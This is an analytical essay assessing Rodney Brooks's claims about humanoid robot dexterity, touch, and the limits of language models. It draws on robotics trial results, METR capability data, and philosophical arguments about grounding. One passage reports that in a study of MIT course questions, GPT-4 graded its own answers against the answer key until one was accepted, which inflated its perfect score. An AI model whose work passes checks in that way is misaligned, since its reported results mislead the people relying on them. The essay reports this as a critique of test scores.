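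His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from the Swedish laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, and fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She then straightens the matches in the box, gets hold of one, fumbles it to the right angle and lights it. The whole task takes her about four times as long.

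But she does light it, and a commenter called Oliver, who builds robot hands, drew nearly the opposite lesson to Brooks's. After relying on touch all her life, the woman found a way to manage without it in about twenty seconds. Oliver was sure that with practice she would do about as well numb as with feeling. He said his own group's soft robot hands manipulate objects for long periods without any sensing, because the material gives way and settles around the object. He still agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion about humanoids.

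Oliver is right that taking a sense away from somebody who learned with it doesn't show that a learner who never had it must fail. But the woman had lost feeling only in her fingertips. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, which is far more than a robot gets from a camera.

Brooks is inconsistent about whether speed matters. When one reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job, he answered that humanoid companies are betting on human dexterity "at the same speed as humans". When another asked whether a slow robot might still be useful, he said he wasn't arguing about speed, only that current approaches won't learn the tasks. The match videos support his argument well if speed matters, but they provide hardly any evidence that current approaches won't learn the tasks at all.

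Brooks mentions in passing an example that supports his case better: reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, telling the objects apart by feel, and pulling out the right one. An ordinary camera on the robot's head doesn't help with this. When a reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and other sensors as substitutes for touch, Brooks said he had no objection to them. He was criticizing training from ordinary colour cameras alone, which is a much narrower claim than the title of his essay suggests.

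### Learning the wrong thing

Brooks has a second objection that better data wouldn't resolve. Robot learning usually aims at a policy, a rule that chooses the robot's current action from its current sensor readings. Brooks thinks that people often follow a plan when they handle objects, and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. If so, a robot would have to learn the plan as well as the adjustments.

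This complaint is odd coming from Brooks, since Kirsh had criticised Brooks's own early robots for being unable to think ahead. Some current systems already separate planning from movement. Google DeepMind's robots use one model to plan a job and track its progress, and another to move the arms and hands. Brooks could fairly reply that he means much more detailed planning, such as deciding when to squeeze, slide or regrip.

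In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks is confident, for the next ten years at least, that the companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He also suspects that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but says this argument "may not hold up". His confidence that they are trying to learn the wrong thing is a little surprising, because in the essay he based that claim on personal experience and a few papers on touch, and hedged it with "probably" and "perhaps".

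### "Pathetic" beyond 2036

In March 2025 Brooks predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has since added that it may improve markedly in that time and still be pathetic. This is hard to test because he gives no measurement for what counts as pathetic. He makes a more testable claim in the September essay, that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. An operating humanoid business with audited profits before late 2035 would refute it.

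Brooks is much more hopeful about hands built for one kind of job. Engineers developed the gripper with two parallel fingers in the mid-1960s, and it is still the most common robot hand. Suction cups have improved greatly over the past eight years, and now pick things out of jumbled piles much better than any hand with fingers. The cup bends to fit the object and suction holds it, so the robot has little to control once it has chosen where to grab. Companies have changed their plastic bags to suit the cups. Brooks thinks visual data alone might be enough to train a suction gripper, and he expects large markets for other hands that handle fruit, clothing, small mechanical parts or frail people.

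### What robots could do in 2026

Google DeepMind's recent models are a fair test of how far robots can get mainly by sight. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the July model as converting vision and language input into motor control. It could use a five-fingered hand on Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to tie knots or seal a ziplock bag, but not reliably. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the hand unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in 36% of the time. It succeeded 44% of the time at tying a rubbish bag, 40% with the ziplock bag and 32% with a dustpan. On a different robot, a two-fingered gripper succeeded 74% of the time at general picking and placing, 79% at gathering tools into kits, and 90% at precise insertion.

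The two light-bulb results fit Brooks's account. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a commentary by the software company eesel AI, says that unscrewing a bulb tolerates small errors, but screwing one in requires keeping it aligned while applying torque. People do that largely by feel. But the gripper's 90% success rate at precise insertion suggests that missing touch isn't the whole explanation; coordinating many finger joints is also hard.

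By November DeepMind had a better model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it tested on more than 200 tasks. The Chinese technology site 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), reported these success rates:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off its hook and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
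| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

That is fast progress, and it suggests that learning has not stalled. But a success rate of two in five at folding trousers is still lower than most eight-year-olds would achieve. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. The July model scored 32% on a dustpan task, and the earlier model in the November comparison scored zero on a dustpan task.

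The result closest to real work comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in trays in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that this was a proof of concept, and that DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. The number of attempts determines how precise the 96% figure is. With 24 successes out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%, while 960 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%. If 96% is the rate per part, a robot handling 200 parts an hour would fail eight times an hour, and somebody would have to deal with each failure.

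Apptronik's chief executive said that the robot reached this level after a few weeks of further training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line. So Mercedes has seen what such a robot can do once engineers have prepared it for one job. The trial provides little evidence that a robot could start a new job without such preparation, which is what the humanoid companies are pitching.

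In 2025 Holson proposed a harder set of challenges, fifteen household tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In one, the robot has to hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand. Brooks cited these as examples of what humanoids can't do. That December the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had done several of the fifteen, including opening a lever-handled door and going through it, using a key, and washing a greasy frying pan, though they didn't succeed on every attempt. The robots worked from camera images and the positions of their own joints, and the company trained them on new demonstrations of each task.

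This is awkward for Brooks's claim about touch, because washing a pan looks like the sort of job that should need it. It is less awkward for his view of humanoids, because the robots had two-fingered grippers and didn't do the dress shirt.

### Better data, and who pays for it

Some researchers are trying to collect the kind of data Brooks wants, and he singles out a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The user puts a hand into a glove with a robot hand fixed rigidly about ten centimetres away, and the robot's fingers copy the user's. Touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. The user feels only forces at the joints. Brooks first wrote that the glove also relayed touch to the user's skin, but he corrected this after checking with Agrawal. He says the device is a step beyond video but still a long way from capturing everything a hand does.

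He overstates when he says that people have no technology for capturing and storing touch. Another MIT group, Edward Adelson's, has been developing GelSight since 2009. This sensor is a soft pad with a camera behind it that films how the pad deforms as it presses on an object. Engineers can store the video and train ordinary neural networks on it. Nobody can yet replay such a recording convincingly on a human fingertip, but a robot doesn't need that to learn from its own pads.

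The cost of collecting data may be the harder problem. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks pointed out in May 2025 that language models could train on writing that already existed, while robotics companies have to pay people to perform manual tasks and record them. Computing power has since begun to supply some of the missing data. 智东西 reports that DeepMind used its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to build simulations from images of real scenes and generate thousands of practice runs, which it combined with real demonstrations. Sutton would approve of this use of computing power, but Brooks would want to know how accurately the simulations reproduce friction and contact forces.

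Brooks has a financial stake in this debate. His company, Robust.AI, sells warehouse robots on wheels, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will take over most human jobs within two years. Holson works there too, as Brooks discloses. Robust.AI would find it easier to raise money if investors lost their enthusiasm for humanoids. Companies that make humanoids have far more at stake, and Tesla's chief executive has talked of $30 trillion in revenue from its humanoid. Brooks's view of the present is therefore more credible when people who sell humanoids share it. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, said at an industry event in late 2025 that humanoids were the right idea but that the technology wasn't good enough yet, and he compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

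Not all roboticists who believe in data favor video. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects general skill to come from large amounts of real robot experience, and has argued that human video and simulation are poor substitutes. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that robots were about 100,000 years of data behind language models. He wants to use conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they gather data while they work. Brooks told a reader much the same, that "Good Old Fashioned Engineering will still have a place". A fleet of 100,000 robots working continuously could close Goldberg's gap in a year, but somebody has to buy the robots first, and they will have to be useful enough with their current hands to justify the price.

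## Does the progress of language models undercut his case?

Brooks also thinks that machines lack an everyday understanding of the world. Language models are a better test of this part of his case than robots are, because a language model isn't limited by motors or sensors. His fullest account of what machines lacked is in a four-part series of essays from 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

### What machines lacked in 2018

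In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks chose seven abilities that AI could barely manage. Some involve seeing, handling objects or navigating. Reading a book, diagnosing a fault and writing software depend more on understanding.

Books are hard for a machine to understand because their authors leave out whatever they expect every reader to know. Brooks borrows an example from Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus of New York University. Somebody sticks a pin in a carrot, pulls it out, and says that "it had a hole". Grammatically, "it" could be the pin, but no human reader considers this. Brooks describes common sense as narrowing a sentence's possible meanings to the plausible ones, and then to the probable ones. He granted that deep learning had picked up bits of common sense, but not in a form that a program could combine and reuse.

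Brooks thinks people diagnose a fault by running a rough simulation of the situation in their heads. A robot that looks after a house should realise that one dark lamp means a dead bulb, and that if there is no power anywhere, it should call the electricity company. He knew of no robot that would notice if the roof had blown off.

Brooks said that AI that could read, debug and improve code was "not even in the same galaxy". He wrote a one-line function in C that reverses a list, replaced every meaningful name with a single letter, and sent it to two colleagues. One worked out on paper what it did, while the other ran experiments and only guessed that it went through a list. Brooks argued that if any AI could understand even the version with meaningful names, every programmer would already be using it.

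### Two jobs and four ages

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks proposed replacing Turing's test with two jobs. In the first, a robot lives for ten or twenty years with an ageing man called Rodney. It cooks, cleans and helps him in the bathroom. It also has to work out what he means when he can no longer find the right noun, and if he wets the bed and asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to tell them.

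The second is a planner with no body that designs a hospital dialysis ward. It chooses the layout, machines and staffing, and then defends its choices to the insurers. Nobody tells it that people in waiting rooms get bored, or that on a day of terrible traffic several patients will arrive late for a treatment they can't skip. Brooks also stipulates that this is the first dialysis ward anyone has designed, so the planner has no earlier examples to learn from. A reader objected that people seldom design anything so complicated well on the first attempt, and that such a planner would already be superintelligent. The objection seems right, so this is a very demanding test of human-level AI.

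The planner is useful because it separates Brooks's case about common sense from his case about bodies. It has no body, so its failures couldn't be blamed on poor physical skills. But Brooks describes this program as an instance of AGI, which fits awkwardly with his insistence, reported in a 2019 *MIT Technology Review* profile, that machines won't become truly intelligent unless they physically engage with the world. He says the planner must be "well grounded in what it is to be human", but doesn't explain how it would get that way. If such a planner is possible, a body is only one way to acquire common sense.

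Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* sets four goals, based on children's abilities, for researchers who want to start work straight away. The last column gives a rough judgement of where AI stands now.

| Goal | Some of his examples | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition of a two-year-old | Knows an oddly built chair is a chair; sees that a rock would do as a seat; recognises giraffes for ever after one drawing | Models that accept images can usually do the first two. They don't normally keep what one picture taught them, because their weights stay fixed in use |
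| Language understanding of a four-year-old | Follows a long conversation, hypotheticals and nonsense; knows which remarks are meant for them | Largely met in writing; less clear in a room full of people talking |
| Dexterity of a six-year-old | Ties shoelaces, uses chopsticks, picks up a cat | Not met |
| Social understanding of an eight-year-old | Knows that a person who didn't see a toy being moved will look in the wrong box | Met on standard written tests, with some strange failures |

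Brooks set no test for any of these because he expected researchers to game any competition. He wanted people to judge after spending a long time with both the system and children of that age.

### Exams and what they prove

In 1961 James Slagle, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that beat MIT undergraduates on a freshman calculus exam. Brooks uses this example to explain the difference between performance and competence. A student who passes calculus can usually also read a graph and notice when an answer is silly, so examiners need to test only a sample of what the student knows. Slagle's program could only find integrals, so examiners could infer much less from its score than from a student's.

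For this reason Brooks was "supremely confident" in 2018 that AI would take more than fifty years, until at least 2068, to meet the requirements for an MIT degree. He said the swimming test that MIT students must pass was not the only obstacle.

Written coursework now looks like the easy part of an engineering degree for AI. In *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, Borges and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. It answered 65.8% of them correctly on average, and it answered 85.1% correctly with at least one of several ways of asking. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models are far stronger. A degree also includes laboratory work and long group projects, which exam questions don't cover. Nobody has therefore refuted the forecast, but the swimming test is now one of the better reasons to believe it.

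Brooks is still right to be suspicious of test scores. Zhang, Drori and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, got a perfect score on a set of questions from MIT courses. Three MIT students then examined the data and found that some of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them. They also found that GPT-4 had graded its own answers against the answer key, and that the procedure had kept prompting it until it accepted one.

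Tests of social understanding show the same problem in a milder form. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on questions about false beliefs, but worse at recognising a faux pas. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) told GPT-3.5 about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly said that a person who read the label would expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the popcorn was visible. This is a clear case of performance without competence, though newer models usually get the question right.

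The distinction has less force against a system that does many things well. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, remarked that a person who can discuss a radiological image can surely also look out of the window and describe the weather, but that nobody could assume this of an AI. A current model can do both if given the two pictures. Slagle's program had only one skill, but as a single system takes on calculus, translation, programming and law, it becomes harder to say what competence it lacks, other than consistency and a body. Inconsistency matters a great deal to anyone relying on the system, but it is a narrower complaint than the one Brooks made in 2018.

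### What the AI of 2026 has overtaken

Of Brooks's examples, the sentence about the carrot and the pin was the first that language models could handle. It is the kind of sentence used in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models scored above 90% by 2019, a year after Brooks's essay. Davis and Marcus, who had supplied his example, thought the test had turned out to be a poor measure of common sense, not that machines now had it.

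Programming is the clearest reversal. Chatbots now routinely explain short functions with the names removed, and programmers have such systems in their editors, as Brooks said they would if the systems existed. In January 2026 Brooks acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants but called programming a narrow field. That is a strange description from him, since in 2018 he had chosen programming because it showed people using spatial models and mental simulation to work out what a program would do.

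METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put this at up to 27 hours for public models on its newest tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in a little under two years. Brooks would object to extending the curve, and many such curves have flattened. But the 27-hour figure doesn't depend on extrapolation, and it counts against his view that human-level AI is very far away.

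Mathematics poses an even bigger problem for his claims about reasoning. In March 2023, Brooks wrote in *What Will Transformers Transform?* that GPT models "cannot reason" and have no model of the world, and that any originality would have to come from "some other sort of engine" attached to them. In May 2025 he still denied that LLMs could reason or tell true from false. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. It is hard to see how a system could contribute to such a proof without reasoning in some sense that a mathematician would care about.

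Today's models first learn to predict text, then train further by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they often use tools that test their output. Brooks could defend his claim by counting the further training and the tools as the other engine. The claim would then be true of a bare text predictor, but we would learn very little from it about the systems people use.

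AI has not been shown to do either of Brooks's two jobs. No robot is close to looking after Rodney. A chatbot can plan a dialysis ward in minutes, but it was trained on descriptions of thousands of existing wards, so this doesn't meet Brooks's condition. Somebody could test this by asking for a ward for an invented treatment and having hospital planners judge the plan. Even then, the full job would take a team months and has no answer key, whereas METR's 27 hours applies to tasks that have one. For household diagnosis, a model can suggest why the lights are out if somebody describes the problem, but Brooks wanted a machine in the house that detects the problem itself.

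### "Their novelty will wear off"

Brooks predicted on 1 January 2023 that large language models "may find a niche", that they were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems, and that their novelty would wear off as people struggled to build real products with them. He did not say when this would happen. At the time he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older symbolic methods, but a year later he said it was language models.

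The "niche" part of Brooks's forecast was wrong, as people did not get bored and leave. In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Use on that scale doesn't show that the products are reliable or will lead to AGI, and the part of his forecast about general intelligence is still open.

In March 2023, Brooks also made forecasts for the years to 2030. He correctly predicted that software resembling existing software would become easier to write, but the forecast was far too modest. He predicted that GPT models would have no viable use in robotics, which looks less likely since Google DeepMind's trial at Mercedes.

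In the same essay, he explains his scepticism by listing about two dozen technologies that people took as signs that human-level AI was near, from the search algorithms of the 1960s to AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. None lived up to the early excitement. He then asks whether he is "just a grumpy old guy" matching patterns, and answers, "Perhaps." The list is a good reason to start out doubtful, but it can't settle the matter, because whatever technology finally succeeds will also have followed many failures.

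### Language without a body

In 2023 Brooks compared a robot taking instructions from GPT to a person listening to Klingon who knows only how the language sounds. The listener may pick up many patterns, but nothing connects the words to things. This is the symbol grounding problem, and it is close to his 1991 argument about how symbols get their meaning.

In September 2025, Brooks conceded that LLMs had become fluent without the grounding in experience that "everyone had expected". He called this head-spinning for most researchers, including himself.

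The concession seriously weakens his advice to engineers. He had argued from the history of evolution that they should get movement and perception working first and let language follow. The builders of LLMs started with language and got it to work, because people with bodies had already written down an enormous amount about the world. Brooks can still say that language first arose in creatures that could move and perceive, and that the models depend on what those creatures produced. But if a machine can learn language from text, engineers don't have to repeat the order in which it evolved.

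In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the further question of whether language models understand what they write. He asks the reader to imagine a being that has never had any senses. It couldn't know what red looks like, but it could apparently do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, and think that it exists. If such a "pure thinker" is possible, thought as such doesn't require senses, and a lack of senses doesn't by itself show that a language model doesn't think. Chalmers doesn't infer that the models do think. His argument is most convincing for mathematics, where AI has done some of its most impressive work.

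On the other side, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine a brilliant octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. The example is less convincing now that chatbots, trained on far more text than two people's messages, give sensible advice about bears. But Bender and Koller's underlying point, that patterns among words don't determine what the words refer to, doesn't depend on the octopus giving bad advice.

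Stronger evidence for Brooks comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025), which compared how people and language models rate some 4,400 words. The models came close to people on qualities such as how emotional a word is. They agreed less on qualities to do with the senses, and least on those to do with movement of parts of the body. Models that had also learned from images did better on the visual qualities. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if Brooks is right, and it suggests that text leaves out much of what a body teaches. It doesn't show that a machine needs that knowledge to reason about other things.

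### What an answer sounds like

Brooks most often responds by questioning how reliable LLMs are. Tangermann, in *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*, quotes him as saying that they are good at "saying what an answer should sound like", which is different from what it should be. Brooks recounted in January 2026 that when he asked ChatGPT how to adapt his compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, to Apple's new chips, it named library functions that looked exactly right but didn't exist.

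He concludes that more training doesn't necessarily help, and that the useful work is building mechanisms around LLMs to "box" them in. He predicts that companies will compete over these mechanisms until 2036. Google's Gemini, for instance, now gives links to its sources so that people can check them.

Language models still invent facts, and Brooks has been right that their output needs checking. His explanation is weaker. He says the models have learned only which word is likely to come next, and infers that they haven't learned facts. But learning mathematics helps a model predict the next line of a correct proof. We can't infer everything a system can do from what its training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected for leaving descendants, and it still produced people who can do algebra.

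The boxes may also support his critics' case. When a coding assistant calls a function that doesn't exist, the computer reports an error, and the assistant reads it and tries something else. Because the assistant acts on its surroundings and responds to what happens, it is at least partly situated by Brooks's own 1991 definitions, though not embodied. If much of the recent progress comes from such feedback, a computer terminal may be able to give a machine some of what Brooks wanted a body to provide.

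### Aircraft and steam engines

In 2020, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compared deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aircraft changed war, trade and travel, and he expected AI to have as large an effect. But he compared reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. A hundred years of better aircraft won't get anybody there, because it takes a rocket, which works on different principles. He admitted that nobody knows how strong the gravity is in this case, so nobody can say how long the trip will take, but he wrote that "we surely know" the vehicle won't have wings.

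By November 2026, Brooks had switched his analogy to the steam engine. As he tells it, steam went from pumping out coal mines in 1712 to driving factories, trains, ships and generators, but new uses stopped appearing around 1900, and it was no use for aeroplanes or rockets. He says current machine learning "may run out of steam" too, but he doesn't claim to know when, or how far it can go first.

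This is a large retreat, at least in wording, from 2020, when he claimed that current methods could not reach human-level AI however much anyone improved them. Now he says that "perhaps" they will need replacing. He is writing about technology in general this time and doesn't withdraw the earlier claim, so he may still believe it. But anyone who doesn't know how far a method can go doesn't know that it will fall short of human-level AI.

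Neither analogy is much use as evidence. Brooks says that he held his beliefs about AI first and then found the comparison with flight. We know that aircraft can't reach the Moon because wings need air and there is none in space, but nobody has a theory of intelligence that identifies a similar limit for neural networks. If much larger models stopped getting better at anything for a long time, that would be a sign of such a limit, but METR's figures so far show models improving.

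The history of steam supports Brooks's practical advice to start work on successors now, but it doesn't show whether a successor has to arrive before human-level AI. Steam's run lasted nearly two centuries, and a run that long for neural networks, counted from the first mathematical neuron in 1943, would end around 2130. AI systems also already do some of the work of AI research, whereas steam engines couldn't help anyone invent the petrol engine. So even if Brooks is right that human-level AI needs a new idea, current methods may help find it.
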